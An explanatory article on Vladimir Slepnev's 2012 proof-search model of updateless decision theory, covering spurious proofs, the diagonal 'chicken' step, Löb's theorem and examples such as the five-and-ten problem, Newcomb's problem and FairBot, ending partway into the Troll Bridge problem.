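# Slepnev's Model of Updateless Decision Theory Without Proof Limits

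## An agent that proves theorems about its own output

Slepnev's model of updateless decision theory without proof limits is a short algorithm for an agent that chooses what to do by proving theorems about its own output. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who writes as cousin_it, posted it on 20 March 2012 on LessWrong, a forum where he and several others were publicly developing a new decision theory. It repairs his 2010 algorithm, which searched for proofs up to a length that the programmer had to fix in advance. The 2012 algorithm needs no such limit. Both algorithms address a puzzle about how a deterministic program with access to its own source code can compare the action it will take with actions it will not take, since it is hard to say what such a comparison means.

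Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that an agent should choose the action or policy that would give the best result if it were the agent's output, judged without first updating on the agent's observations. (A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation.) Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In his first example, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and treats the coin as settled has $100 to lose and nothing to gain. Before the toss, however, an agent that starts with $100 and would pay can expect to end with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that would refuse keeps its $100 either way. UDT therefore recommends paying. Causal and evidential decision theory,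 the two most common alternatives, recommend refusing once the coin has landed, although both would favour agreeing to pay if asked before the toss (LessWrong wiki, *Updateless Decision Theory*, 2025).

Dai modeled the world as a program that calls the agent's decision algorithm as a subroutine. To choose between outputs, the agent works out how that program would run given each of them. Dai had no account of how to do this, so he used a placeholder, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs about the consequences. Slepnev's 2010 algorithm replaces the placeholder with a search for proofs. Slepnev claimed credit only for the formalization and attributed the ideas behind it to Dai, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Vladimir Nesov, who later worked on these models with him.

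The problems that follow contain no coin and no observation, so the "updateless" part of UDT plays no role in them. Nesov remarked in the comments under *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), a later post by Slepnev, that such toy problems use no prior probabilities, just one definition of utility. The problems do keep the other half of UDT, in which the agent judges an action by what follows from its outputting that action.

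### The world and the agent as programs

The world program U takes no inputs and returns a number, the utility. U contains the agent program A, which returns an action. A has access to the full source code of both programs. It can refer to its own code through a standard trick called quining.

Newcomb's problem makes a good first U. There are two closed boxes, and the agent may take both or only the second. Box 1 holds $1,000. Box 2 holds $1,000,000 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take box 2 alone, and otherwise nothing. Write action 1 for taking box 2 alone and action 2 for taking both:

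```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if A() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

The prediction is an earlier call to A. Since A is deterministic, both calls return the same value, and U returns 1,000,000 if that value is 1 and 1,000 if it is 2.

So A should return 1, but it is hard to say why. U has no inputs, so its text fixes its output, and the same is true of A. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe the general problem. They point out that a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action, so it is unclear what other actions it "could have taken" and what the environment is in which it takes them.

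Readers of Slepnev's post suggested that A could try out each action by replacing every "A()" in U with 1, running the result, doing the same with 2, and comparing. This works for the code above, but it fails in a version of Newcomb's problem that Nesov (2010) gave in *Controlling Constant Programs*. In that version, the line that fills box 2 calls a separate program, `predictor()`, whose code looks nothing like A's but which always returns the same answer. Replacing A() with a constant doesn't change the prediction, so taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whatever box 2 contains. An agent that reasons this way takes both boxes, but `predictor()` has returned the same choice, so box 2 is empty and the agent gets $1,000. A's output affects every part of U that is logically tied to it, including parts that don't mention A, and A has to find those parts by proof.

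### Searching up to a fixed length

The algorithm in Slepnev (2010), *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, runs as follows.

1. Go through every proof, up to some maximum length, in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.
2. Keep each proof whose conclusion has the form "A()=a implies U()=u", for any action a and any utility u.
3. Return the action a that goes with the highest u.

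Nesov and Slepnev call a theorem of this form a moral argument, because proving it gives the agent grounds to act. In Newcomb's problem, two moral arguments have very short proofs. If A()=2, then box 2 is empty and U returns 0 + 1,000. If A()=1, then box 2 is full and U returns 1,000,000. Both are intended proofs, which follow from how U uses the agent's output, without analyzing A's code. The search finds both proofs, and A returns 1 because 1,000,000 is the larger number.

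A never runs U, so it never calls itself, and it halts because there are finitely many proofs to check. The number of proofs is astronomical, but in a set of undated slides, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev says he is not interested in efficient algorithms and asks what the correct decision is, "never mind the reasoning cost".

The word "implies" should trouble a reader. In logic, "X implies Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so if X is false, the implication holds whatever Y is. One can also derive this in two steps: given X, "X or Y" follows, and since X is false, Y must hold. A returns 1, so "A()=2" is false, and both "A()=2 implies U()=0" and "A()=2 implies U()=a billion" are true.

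Worse, these statements are provable. A halts after finitely many steps, so its whole run can be written out as a proof that it returns 1 and therefore does not return 2. The same method works for any deterministic program that halts and any action it does not take. Every moral argument about action 2 then follows, whatever utility it assigns. Such a proof is valid but spurious, because its conclusion holds only because the agent does not take the action, and it carries no information about what U does with that action.

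The written-out run cannot mislead A, because it records the checking of every proof up to the limit and so is far longer than the limit. But there might be a cleverer, shorter proof that A()≠2. Slepnev's argument against this possibility is very weird, as he warned his readers.

Suppose the search finds the intended proof that A()=2 implies U()=1,000 and also a spurious proof that A()=2 implies U()=2,000. U returns only one number, so together the two theorems show that A()=2 leads to a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a few more lines prove that A()=2 implies U()=1,000,000,000. If the limit allows those lines, the search finds that proof too. A billion is more than a million, so A returns 2. But the system has proved that A does not return 2, which is now false. If the system proves no such falsehoods, the spurious proof cannot exist.

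A proof system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger requirement, since a consistent system can still prove something false. The distinction hardly matters for the 2010 agent. If A returned 2 after Peano arithmetic proved that it would not, the written-out run would be a proof that it did, so Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent. The distinction matters once A can consult a device that no ordinary program could replace, because the system may then be unable to prove what A returns. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) gives A such a device. Slepnev first wrote there that proving something false about A's output would make the system inconsistent, and changed the word to "unsound" when a reader objected.

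The explosion into arbitrary utilities needs spare room under the proof limit, so it doesn't rule out a spurious proof whose length is just below the limit. Such a proof would do no harm, because the agent acts on the highest utility it finds. Suppose A returns an action because it found a theorem that taking the action implies utility u. The theorem's premise is now true, so if the proof system is sound, U returns u. The search also found the intended proof for action 1, so u is at least 1,000,000, and U returns that much only when A()=1. A spurious theorem that gives an action too low a utility is outranked by the intended theorem about the same action. One that gives an action too high a utility would have led A to take that action, making the theorem false, which soundness rules out. This argument requires the limit to be large enough to include the intended proof for every action.

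A commenter on the 2010 post asked why A cannot go through the same reasoning, conclude that it will return 1, and so prove A()≠2. The reasoning assumes that the proof system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Someone outside who trusts Peano arithmetic can easily predict what A will return, but A's proof search cannot assume consistency, so it rules out neither action, even though one of them is logically impossible. This is the reduction of "could" that Slepnev's title refers to.

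### Stopping at the first proof

A can choose badly even if it relies only on true statements, as another comment under the same post shows. Suppose U returns 1,000 if A()=1 and 5 otherwise. Suppose also that A's proof search is replaced by an adviser that asserts "A()=1 implies U()=1" and "A()=2 implies U()=5". A returns 2 and gets 5. Both assertions are true, the first because A did not return 1. Slepnev replied that the adviser can be "100% truthful and evil at the same time". The 2010 agent is safe from this because its search is exhaustive, so it finds the intended proof whatever else it finds.

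Take away the limit and the search can no longer be exhaustive, since there are infinitely many proofs and A has to return something. The obvious rule is to stop as soon as there is one proof for each action, and then to return the action with the higher utility. Try this on a problem even simpler than Newcomb's:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

This is a form of the five-and-ten problem, which is usually described with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill from a table. Action 2 is better. But suppose the search first finds the intended proof that A()=1 implies U()=5, then a spurious proof that A()=2 implies U()=0. The search stops because it has a proof for each action, and A returns 1 because 5 is greater than 0.

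The proof system is still sound and consistent. Because A returned 1, "A()=2" is false, so "A()=2 implies U()=0" is true, as the proof concluded. If A had kept searching, it would have found the intended proof that A()=2 implies U()=10, and with it the contradiction that protected the 2010 agent. Instead, A stopped searching and acted on the theorem, which made the theorem true. Later evidence can't correct the mistake, because A never takes action 2 and never gets the 10.

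In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), posted five days after the model without limits, Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that such proofs are a problem for UDT. The example above shows only that the bad outcome is internally consistent. As Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency*, whether A reaches that outcome depends on the order of the proof search. Showing that some orders do produce it requires Löb's theorem.

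It would help if A could recognize and discard spurious proofs. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, describes the conclusion of such a proof as true by a kind of accident, with no connection to what U does for agents that take the action. A person looking at two lines of code can see this, but A can't test for it, because the spurious theorem and the intended one have the same form and both have valid proofs. In the halting-oracle post, Slepnev said the bigger problem was the lack of any exact line between "silly" and "serious" counterfactuals.

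He also described there the choice a programmer faces with the 2010 approach: whether to set a proof limit. With a fixed limit, the agent's good behaviour depends on what he called a "magic constant", which can't be obtained from U. A limit large enough for Newcomb's problem will be too small for some other world program whose intended proofs are longer. With no limit, the agent may stop at a spurious proof before it finds the intended one. If the programmer makes it keep searching after the first proof, any number chosen in advance for how long it should continue is another magic constant.

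## The three steps and the argument that they work

The algorithm that Slepnev posted in 2012 gets this number from the proofs it finds. A runs in three steps.

1. Search for proofs of statements of the form "A()=a implies U()=u", with no limit on length, until there is at least one for each possible action a.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof kept from step 1, and let f be a fast-growing function, such as f(L) = 10^L. Search the proofs shorter than f(L) for one that concludes "A()≠a" for some action a. If there is one, return a.
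3. Otherwise, return the action that goes with the highest utility found in step 1.

Only step 1 has no limit. Once it finishes, L is a definite number, so step 2 has finitely many proofs to check. But step 1 finishes only if every action has a proof of the required form. Suppose U returns a number for actions 1 and 2 and runs forever for action 3. There may then be no theorem about what U returns if A()=3, in which case A will search for one forever. The 2010 algorithm avoids this problem because its search always ends. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, A can use the oracle to check whether a proof exists, and it gives up if there is none. A reader there suggested counting such an action as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work, though he was reluctant to call the result optimal. The 2012 agent can't do this because it never finds out that a proof is missing.

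Step 2 looks perverse because A searches for a proof that it will not take some action and, if it finds one, takes that action. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov 2012) introduces the trick through the halting problem, which asks for a program that can tell whether any given program eventually stops. No such program exists, because another program could use it to predict its own behavior and then do the opposite. Logicians call this kind of argument diagonal, so step 2 is called the "diagonal step". It is also called "playing chicken with the universe". In a comment under the halting-oracle post, Nesov recalled working out the rule that April in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

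### The argument on the 5-or-10 problem

In the 5-or-10 problem, the danger was that A would stop at a spurious proof that A()=2 implies U()=0 and return 1.

Some made-up lengths help show why the new algorithm avoids this. Suppose the spurious proof has 200 symbols and the intended proof that A()=2 implies U()=10 has 150. A might still find the spurious proof first, because step 1 doesn't require it to check proofs in order of length. If the proof it keeps for action 1 is shorter than 200 symbols, L is 200.

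Step 2 now covers every proof shorter than 10^200 symbols. One of them consists of the spurious proof, then the intended proof, then a few lines showing that U can't return both 0 and 10, so A()≠2. If those last lines take 40 symbols, the whole disproof takes 390, which is well under the limit. A therefore finds it and returns 2, so the system has proved a false statement, A()≠2.

A sound system proves no falsehoods, so A can't have found the spurious proof, or a proof of any other wrong utility for either action. (If step 2 reached a disproof of action 1 first, A would return 1, and the system would again have proved something false.) In step 1, A therefore finds that action 1 gives 5 and action 2 gives 10. In step 2, A finds no disproof of either action, because it would falsify any disproof by acting on it. In step 3, A returns 2 and gets 10.

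The particular numbers don't matter much. Let k be the length of the intended proof for an action, and let c be the number of symbols needed to turn two conflicting proofs into a disproof. A spurious proof kept from step 1 has at most L symbols, so the disproof has at most L + k + c. The argument works if, for every action,

L + k + c < f(L).

Nobody knows L before the search, but Slepnev had a rough lower bound. L is probably larger than the length of U's source code, because a proof has to include the statement it proves, and that statement is about U. The five lines of the 5-or-10 problem come to about 60 characters, not counting A's code, which U also contains. So f(L) is at least 10^60, while the intended proofs only require reading off a line of U. A larger L makes the condition easier to meet, because 10^L grows much faster than L.

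Slepnev's argument appeals to soundness. Consistency would be enough, although he didn't say so. The 2012 agent, like the 2010 one, is an ordinary program, so its run can be written out as a proof of what it did. If it took an action because it had found a proof that it wouldn't, the two proofs would contradict each other.

### How step 2 protects the first proof

One reader of the 2012 post objected that step 2 seems only to check the proofs, and that it does nothing useful when it finds a problem. In a consistent system, it never finds one. Nesov replied that step 2 still has a tangible effect, because spurious proofs would be shorter without it.

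The proofs are partly about A's code, so adding step 2 to the code changes which statements have short proofs. Without step 2, there could be a 390-symbol proof that A()≠2, which would be true because A returns 1. With step 2, no disproof of any action can be shorter than f(L). Combining a theorem that gives an action the wrong utility with the intended theorem yields a disproof of that action, so the wrong theorem's proof must have at least f(L) − k − c symbols. The proof that writes out A's whole run still exists, but as in the 2010 model, it is longer than the limit, which is now f(L).

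Nesov saw the algorithm as a combination of two older ideas, each with a flaw. The first was to treat the moral argument with the shortest proof as the most natural one, but this means little if a competing argument has a proof almost as short. The second was to use the diagonal step to ensure that any spurious proofs are longer than some limit, but the programmer had to choose that limit in advance. The 2012 agent accepts the first moral arguments it finds, then uses the diagonal step to ensure that any competing arguments have much longer proofs.

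Benson-Tilsen found that something like the diagonal step is unavoidable for a class of simple agents with a halting oracle. For each action, his agent searches a list of possible utilities and stores the first one that has a proof. If the system could prove that the agent won't take an action, it could also prove every utility for that action, and the agent would store the first utility on the list. If every list started with an infinite utility, that action would look infinitely good and the agent would take it, which is the diagonal step in another form. Benson-Tilsen proved that only this ordering, or one that starts with the highest possible utility, guarantees the best result when the agent knows just the available actions and the possible utilities. He still found the strategy unappealing, because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself and it isn't clear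 that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the step.

### How fast f has to grow

Another reader asked why f has to grow quickly. Step 1 keeps no proof longer than L, so f(L) = L+1 might seem enough. Nesov objected that with f(L) = L+1, two moral arguments could give the same action different utilities with proofs of nearly the same length, say L and L+10. A difference that small is no reason to prefer the shorter proof.

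In a follow-up, a commenter defended L+1 on the grounds that many spurious proofs first prove A()≠a and then derive the rest from it. The disproof is then part of the spurious proof, so it is shorter than L, and a search up to L will find it. The commenter asked whether anyone had an example of a spurious proof that works differently. Slepnev agreed that L+1 should work in practice. He wanted a fast-growing f mainly for reassurance, and because it makes theorems about the agent easier to prove.

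If the second search has a limit of only L+1, the argument from combining two proofs no longer works, because L + k + c is never less than L+1 and the condition above fails. In the example with made-up lengths, A would stop its second search at 200 symbols and miss the disproof at 390. A limit of 10^L is far more than the simple problems require. When the spurious and the intended proof both have length L or less, the disproof is only a few steps longer than 2L, as Nesov had already worked out for a search whose length the programmer knows in advance. The exponential limit is meant for cases where A finds a short spurious proof while the intended one is much longer.

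Misleading proofs of the kind the comment asked about exist, at least for another agent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe that returns 5 for action 2. For action 1, it returns 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that A()=1 implies U()=10, and action 2 otherwise.

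Suppose A()=1. Then Peano arithmetic proves that A()=1 implies U()=10. It also proves A()=1, since A's search for that proof succeeds after finitely many steps. It therefore proves U()=10, and hence its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so U returns 0. This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves that A()=1 implies U()=0. But Peano arithmetic is consistent, and one would like to say that action 1 would have been worth 10.

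This proof doesn't rely on proving A()≠1. Peano arithmetic can't prove that here, so a diagonal step would find no such proof, however large f is. The example doesn't refute Slepnev's argument, because the argument requires an intended proof for every action, and here a proof that action 1 gives 10 would require Peano arithmetic to prove its own consistency. The example does count against the idea that a short proof shows that a consequence is genuine.

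### Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Slepnev said that his argument extends by analogy to other simple problems. In Newcomb's problem, where A()=1 means taking only box 2, the spurious theorem would be that A()=1 implies U()=0, which would lead A to take both boxes. Together with the intended theorem, it gives a disproof of A()=1. Step 2 finds this disproof and A takes only box 2, so the system is inconsistent. If the system is consistent, therefore, A finds the correct utilities and gets the million.

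The halting-oracle post uses the same pair of lemmas, one showing that the right theorems are provable and the other that the wrong ones are not. In that post, the wrong theorems have no proofs of any length, while in the 2012 model they have proofs but A stops long before reaching them.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the symmetric version, both players have the same payoffs and run the same program. Let action 1 be cooperating and action 2 defecting, with some typical payoffs:

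```
def U():
    me = A()
    other = A()
    if me == 1:
        return 2 if other == 1 else 0
    else:
        return 3 if other == 1 else 1
```

The two calls return the same value, so A()=1 implies U()=2 and A()=2 implies U()=1. The payoffs of 3 and 0 never occur. If A found a spurious proof that cooperating gives 0, it would defect. But that proof, combined with the proof that A()=1 implies U()=2, would disprove A()=1, so the same argument as before applies and A cooperates.

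Nesov pointed out that an agent can hide its own decision from itself and still be predictable enough for cooperation. The diagonal step rules out short proofs that A cooperates, but cooperation needs only a short proof that if A cooperates, the other player does too, and that statement can still have one. The symmetric case is the easy one. In the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, one comment called it trivial given an oracle, the case of players with different programs moderately difficult, and the case of players with different payoffs very difficult.

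### Why the form of U matters

Several of these difficulties would disappear if U took the action as an argument. A could then compute U(1) and U(2) and return whichever action gave the higher value, without proving anything about itself. A reader of the 2012 post suggested this and argued that one can always rewrite U in that form.

Slepnev replied that one can rewrite a program without arguments as a function of the agent in many ways. One rewrite takes an argument, ignores it, and repeats the original code. Another, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, replaces A's own move with the argument but misses a slightly altered copy of A, just as substitution missed `predictor()`. A would then defect against a player who does whatever A does. Slepnev thought that physics resembles a program without arguments more than a function that takes the agent as input, so an agent in the real world would not be given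 the right rewrite.

One could also pass U the agent's whole program instead of its action. Slepnev considered this much harder to reason about, because the rewritten U could do anything when given a program other than A. Benson-Tilsen avoids this difficulty by assuming that utility depends only on the action taken. He notes that an agent could then evaluate each policy by proving what U returns for a program that follows it. He kept to proofs about A itself because he wanted to understand agents that recognize copies of themselves by deduction.

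Because A searches for proofs, its behaviour can depend on how U is written. Slepnev acknowledged that his proof of correctness may fail if U is replaced with a logically equivalent program, and he didn't mind. Two programs without inputs are equivalent if they return the same value. In the 5-or-10 problem, A returns 2 and U therefore returns 10, so U is equivalent to a program whose only line is `return 10`. A decision theory should treat these two programs differently, because A's choice makes no difference in the second.

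Some rewrites that seem harmless can still cause trouble, though. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* considers a version of the 5-or-10 problem in which U does a long computation before returning 10. The intended proof about action 2 now has to cover the computation. A spurious proof that action 1 is best doesn't need to cover that branch of U, so its length stays about the same. In terms of the condition above, k grows while L may not. With L at 200, f(L) is so large that the guarantee would still hold if the intended proof had a billion symbols. It fails only if the computation is so long, and so hard to summarize, that k comes close to 10^200.

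Slepnev gave this limit himself, writing that A will fail on problems where spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than intended ones, or shorter still if f grows faster. He thought malicious examples could probably be constructed, even among problems where only the agent's decision matters, but he hadn't yet found any. Choosing a faster-growing f moves the limit but doesn't remove it. For any computable f, there are short programs that halt but whose output has no proof of length f(n) or less, where n is the program's length. Otherwise, one could solve the halting problem by searching all proofs up to that length. If U contains such a program and A finds a short spurious proof, step 2 may stop too soon.

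The fast-growing f also makes A very slow. Step 2 ends early only if it finds a disproof, which never happens in a consistent system, so A has to check every proof shorter than f(L) even on the easiest problem. If L is 200 and proofs use an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are roughly 50^(10^200) strings to check. Setting f(L) = 3L would still cover the 390-symbol disproof and reduce the number to roughly 50^600. No computer could finish either search, but Slepnev was not aiming for efficiency.

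## Löb's theorem and proofs that make themselves true

Slepnev's argument for the three-step agent, in his post of 20 March 2012, combines two conflicting proofs. The post doesn't mention Löb's theorem, which he introduced five days later in his follow-up on self-fulfilling proofs. An agent that stops at a spurious proof makes the proof's conclusion true. This doesn't show that such a proof exists, but Löb's theorem does for some agents.

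Löb's theorem concerns what a system can prove about its own proofs. For any statement X, if Peano arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X", it also proves X.

Löb's theorem is surprising because anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic would accept "if X is provable, then X" for every X, true or false. Yet Peano arithmetic can prove this only for statements X that it proves anyway. For example, let X be "0=1". Since 0 isn't 1, "if 0=1 is provable, then 0=1" is true only if 0=1 is not provable, meaning that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If Peano arithmetic proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0=1, so it would be inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is therefore a special case of Löb's.

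Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X", and add "X is false" to it as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove X. But any contradiction in the enlarged system would give a proof by contradiction of X in Peano arithmetic. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic therefore proves X.

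Suppose a program reacts to a proof of X by doing something that makes X true. This follows from the program's code, so Peano arithmetic can prove that if X is provable, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, a proof of X therefore exists, even if only the program's reaction to the proof makes X true.

### A searcher that misleads the agent

In the follow-up, A doesn't search for proofs. Another program, Q, supplies one, and A checks it:

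```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10

def A(proof):
    if proof validly shows that some action a is best:
        return a
    return an action chosen in some other way
```

Here, "a is best" means that for some utility u, A(Q())=a implies U()=u, and A(Q())≠a implies U()≤u. Because the second implication covers all the other actions, A needs only one such proof. Slepnev first tried giving A a proof P about the value of A(P), without using Q, but P would then have to contain itself. A proof about A(Q()) only has to contain the code of Q, which is short.

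Q goes through all proofs until it finds one that proves X, which it returns. X is the statement "A(Q())=1 implies U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 implies U ...". If A takes action 2, U returns 10 and the second half of X is false. So X is true only if A takes the worse action, which makes it seem unlikely to be a theorem.

The argument that A does so has five steps.

1. Suppose X is provable. Q goes through every proof, so it finds a proof of X and passes it to A.
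2. A checks the proof, finds that it is valid, and returns 1.
3. U returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because its premise, that A does not return 1, is false.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use nothing but the code of the three programs, so the proof system can carry them out. It therefore proves "if X is provable, then X".
5. By Löb's theorem, X is provable. Q finds a proof of it, A returns 1, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

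The system has proved nothing false. Unlike the hypothetical truthful but evil adviser in the comments on the 2010 post, Q is a program that anyone could write. In the comments under *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Nesov traced the danger to Q accepting only a spurious argument and A acting on whatever Q finds. An ordinary search would accept the intended proof as well. Q's search doesn't run forever, because what Nesov called its "motivated skepticism" is enough to make the spurious proof exist. Slepnev concluded that an agent's source of mathematical arguments must do more than supply only valid ones, because valid arguments can lead the agent to take any action.

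Q is slow because the number of proofs it checks grows exponentially with their length. Slepnev tried and failed to write a faster Q that would construct the proof directly by following the steps of Löb's theorem, and he asked whether this was possible. A commenter called gRR sketched a program that joins a proof of "if Q returns a valid proof of X, then X" to a proof that Q's output is valid, but left both proofs to be filled in.

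### Searching in order of length

Another commenter, orthonormal, asked about an A that does its own search, going through proofs from shortest to longest and acting on the first one that shows some action to be best. orthonormal wanted to know whether someone could write a U that makes a spurious proof come first. Slepnev didn't know.

The Löb argument fails at its first step. A proof of X may exist, but A might find a different proof first, such as the intended proof that action 2 is best. A would then return 2, and X would be false. So the system can't prove "if X is provable, then X" from A's code alone.

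gRR tried several times to design U so that this couldn't happen. In one version, U does its own search up to some large limit. If it finds a proof that a rival action a is best with utility u, it returns u−1 if A takes a and u+1 if A doesn't, which makes the rival theorem false. A sound system would then have no such proof within the limit. Slepnev replied that the argument has to take place inside A's proof system, which can't assume its own soundness, because soundness implies consistency.

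gRR then had U search for a proof of X before looking for any rivals, and return 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else if it found one. This does make "if X has a short enough proof, then X" apparent from U's code. But it works too well. U finds the proof whichever agent is playing, so it never reaches the line that returns 10. Action 1 really is best, and an agent that takes it has made no mistake, as gRR noticed. A last attempt gave U a stronger proof system than A's. Slepnev pointed out that one step treated two statements as incompatible when both could be true, and the thread contains no repair.

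For some search orders, though, an agent that runs its own search does choose wrongly because of Löb's theorem. Benson-Tilsen gives the argument for his agent with a halting oracle, which stores the first provable utility on each action's list. In the 5-or-10 problem, suppose the agent tries 5 first for action 1, and tries 0 before 10 for action 2. If the system proves that A()=1, it also proves that A()≠2, and therefore that A()=2 implies U()=0. The agent then stores 5 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and returns 1. So if "A()=1" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable, and the agent takes the 5.

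The argument depends on going from "a proof exists" to "A will find that proof first". The system can take this step only if it can establish the search order. Benson-Tilsen notes that it can't always establish this order, because the same reasoning would then also prove that A()=2, and the system would be inconsistent.

Slepnev worried that a bad search order could arise by accident. In the version of the 5-or-10 problem where U does a long computation before it returns 10, the computation lengthens only the intended proof. The proof of X can skip the computation because it shows that A takes action 1, which makes the second half of X true whatever the other branch contains. A programmer might reasonably have the searcher start with the actions likely to have short proofs. Here it would start with action 1, and it might settle on X without ever considering action 2. If the long computation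 ended in 0 instead of 10, the same searcher might choose the right action because of a spurious proof, and the result would not reveal the fault.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of X exists but doesn't limit its length. An agent that halts reads only finitely many proofs. In 2012 Slepnev sketched bounded versions of Gödel's and Löb's theorems, which suggest that such a limit may not keep the agent from finding self-fulfilling proofs.

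His bounded Gödel theorem states that there is a computable function h such that if a system proves in n symbols that it has no contradiction of length h(n) or less, the system is inconsistent. The proof uses a program, R, that resembles the diagonal step. R searches proofs up to a limit well above n for one that settles whether R will print anything, and if it finds one, it does the opposite of what was proved. A written-out run of R would then contradict that proof, and h grows fast enough for the whole contradiction to have fewer than h(n) symbols. If the system has proved in n symbols that there is no such contradiction, it can prove in slightly more than n symbols that R finds nothing and prints nothing. That proof is within R's limit, so R finds it and prints something, and the system is therefore inconsistent.

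The bounded Löb theorem follows in the same way that the ordinary one follows from Gödel's theorem. If a system proves in n symbols the statement "if X has a proof of at most h(n) symbols, then X", then it also proves X.

Slepnev's h grows faster than an exponential. Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong contributor, counted symbols more carefully and found that a much smaller gap is enough. Let g(n) be the number of symbols that a system needs to confirm a proof of length n. In Armstrong's version, a system is inconsistent if it can prove in slightly fewer than n symbols that it contains no contradiction up to length about g(n)+n. He guessed that g(n) is at worst about n², though he left this and a few other assumptions unproved. If he is right, a consistent system needs at least roughly √m symbols to prove that it contains no contradiction up to length m.

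Logicians already had results of this kind. Although a consistent system can't prove that it is consistent, it can prove that it has no contradiction up to any given length, with a proof that gets longer as that length increases. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) credits H. Friedman, in unpublished work, and Pavel Pudlák, in a 1986 paper, with estimates of how long these proofs have to be. According to *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), ruling out contradictions up to length n takes at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above 0, and for many systems some polynomial in n is enough.

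Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for statements p(k) that depend on a number k, such as the limit on a program's search. Suppose a system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. (This f is unrelated to the one in step 2.) If f grows fast enough, the system then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. How fast f must grow depends on how long a proof the system needs to verify another proof. Critch expects this length to be roughly proportional to the length of the original proof in practical proof systems, in which case f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

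Critch's main example is FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read its opponent's code. It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots with the same limit k cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and at first they all got it wrong. Each program's search seems to depend on the other's result, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. To see why they cooperate, let p(k) be the statement that FairBot with limit k cooperates with a copy of itself. A proof of p(k) with at most k symbols would make FairBot cooperate, so p(k) would be true. By the theorem, it follows that p(k) is true for all sufficiently large k.

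The same reasoning applies to Q if it stops after k symbols and returns nothing when it hasn't found a proof of X. For large k it still finds a proof, because the general proof has a fixed length and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols. A larger limit makes a searcher like Q more dangerous. The 2010 agent avoids this problem because its search also accepts the intended proofs.

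### Trying the argument on the three-step agent

Slepnev's two posts don't apply Löb's argument to the three-step agent, but one can try it informally on the 5-or-10 problem, where the spurious statement W is "A()=2 implies U()=0". Without step 2, an agent that found a proof of W before the intended proof would return 1, and W would then be true, as the Löb argument requires.

Suppose first that the intended proof about action 2 is short. If A found a proof of W, step 2 would turn the two proofs into a disproof of action 2, as before, and A would return 2, making W false. So the system can no longer prove "if W is provable, then W" from A's code.

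Suppose that U does a computation so long that the intended proof has more than f(L) symbols. Step 2 then can't combine the two proofs within its limit. If it finds no other disproof, A returns 1 and W is true. For the Löb argument to work again, the system would have to prove that step 2 finds no disproof of action 2. Since a contradiction leads to a disproof of anything in a few more lines, that proof would also show that the system has no contradiction up to a length of nearly f(L).

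Such a proof exists if the system is consistent, but it is long. With L at 200 and f(L) at 10^200, it needs about 10^100 symbols if Armstrong's guess is right. A proof of W that A keeps in step 1 has at most 200 symbols, so it can't include this one. If f(L) were only L+1, the same estimate would give about 14 symbols, which would fit. A fast-growing f therefore seems to give some protection even when the intended proof is out of reach, though Slepnev didn't claim this. This argument is a sketch, and it covers only spurious proofs that work by showing that step 2 finds nothing. A proof of W could work differently if U were designed to make W true even when step 2 finds something.

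*Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem of this kind. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying is worth 0. Crossing is worth 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent, but if it is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

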